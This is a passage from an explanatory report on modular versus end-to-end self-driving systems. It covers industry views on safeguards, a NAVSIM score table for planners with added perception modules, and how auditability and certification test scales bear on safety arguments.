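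Waymo and NVIDIA, which both use large models, agree with Mobileye that an end-to-end model should not be the only safeguard. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns that even the best models still hallucinate. In Kani's announcement, *NVIDIA Launches NVIDIA Halos, a Full-Stack, Comprehensive Safety System for Autonomous Vehicles*, NVIDIA researcher Marco Pavone says that systems developed end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", in which engineers verify the parts and combine the results.

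### Comparing the designs

Kapse finds few studies that directly compare modular and end-to-end driving, and no standard benchmark for doing so. The review offers twelve yes-or-no questions for choosing a design. The resulting recommendations fully or partly matched seven of ten published systems, but this agreement with developers' choices doesn't show which designs were safer.

*Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It adds perception modules to existing end-to-end planners. A segmentation module labels parts of the scene as road, vehicles and so on, and a detection module locates objects. The table shows NAVSIM scores out of 100, which combine measures of collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.

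| Planner | No added module | Segmentation | Detection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 91.2 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| Drive-JEPA | 92.1 | 91.9 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| LTF | 86.1 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| MeanFuser | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 89.3 |

The added modules made almost no difference to performance on this test, changing scores by at most 0.3 points, while the planners themselves differ by up to 6 points. All the systems were still end-to-end planners, so the study does not show how a fully modular system would compare. *Lao Siji* also warns that scores on open-loop tests such as NAVSIM only weakly reflect how well a model drives in closed-loop tests.

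The scores do not measure auditability. A module that leaves the score unchanged might still help an investigator by recording where the system located a person. To compare how auditable the designs are, researchers could plant the same fault in each, such as poor recognition of dark clothing, and measure how often independent auditors find it and how long they take.

A system can be safe without being easy to audit, and vice versa. Uber's software left a detailed record of how it failed, but the car still killed someone. Tesla's system may drive more safely than people do, but the public cannot examine the file meant to prove it. Part of that problem is unrelated to the design, since a company can seal a modular system's records too.

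How much auditability a certifier needs depends partly on how strict the safety target is. If the truck only moved around a closed depot at walking pace, the authority might accept a limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters. The integrator could test that with 3,000 staged encounters, whether the truck used one model or several, much as the makers of IDx-DR tested their complete system. One large model might then be easier, because it would have fewer versions and interfaces to manage. On public roads, direct testing would take 3 million encounters, so the integrator would need to build the safety argument from smaller pieces of evidence, but a single model without a checker has no separate components to test.
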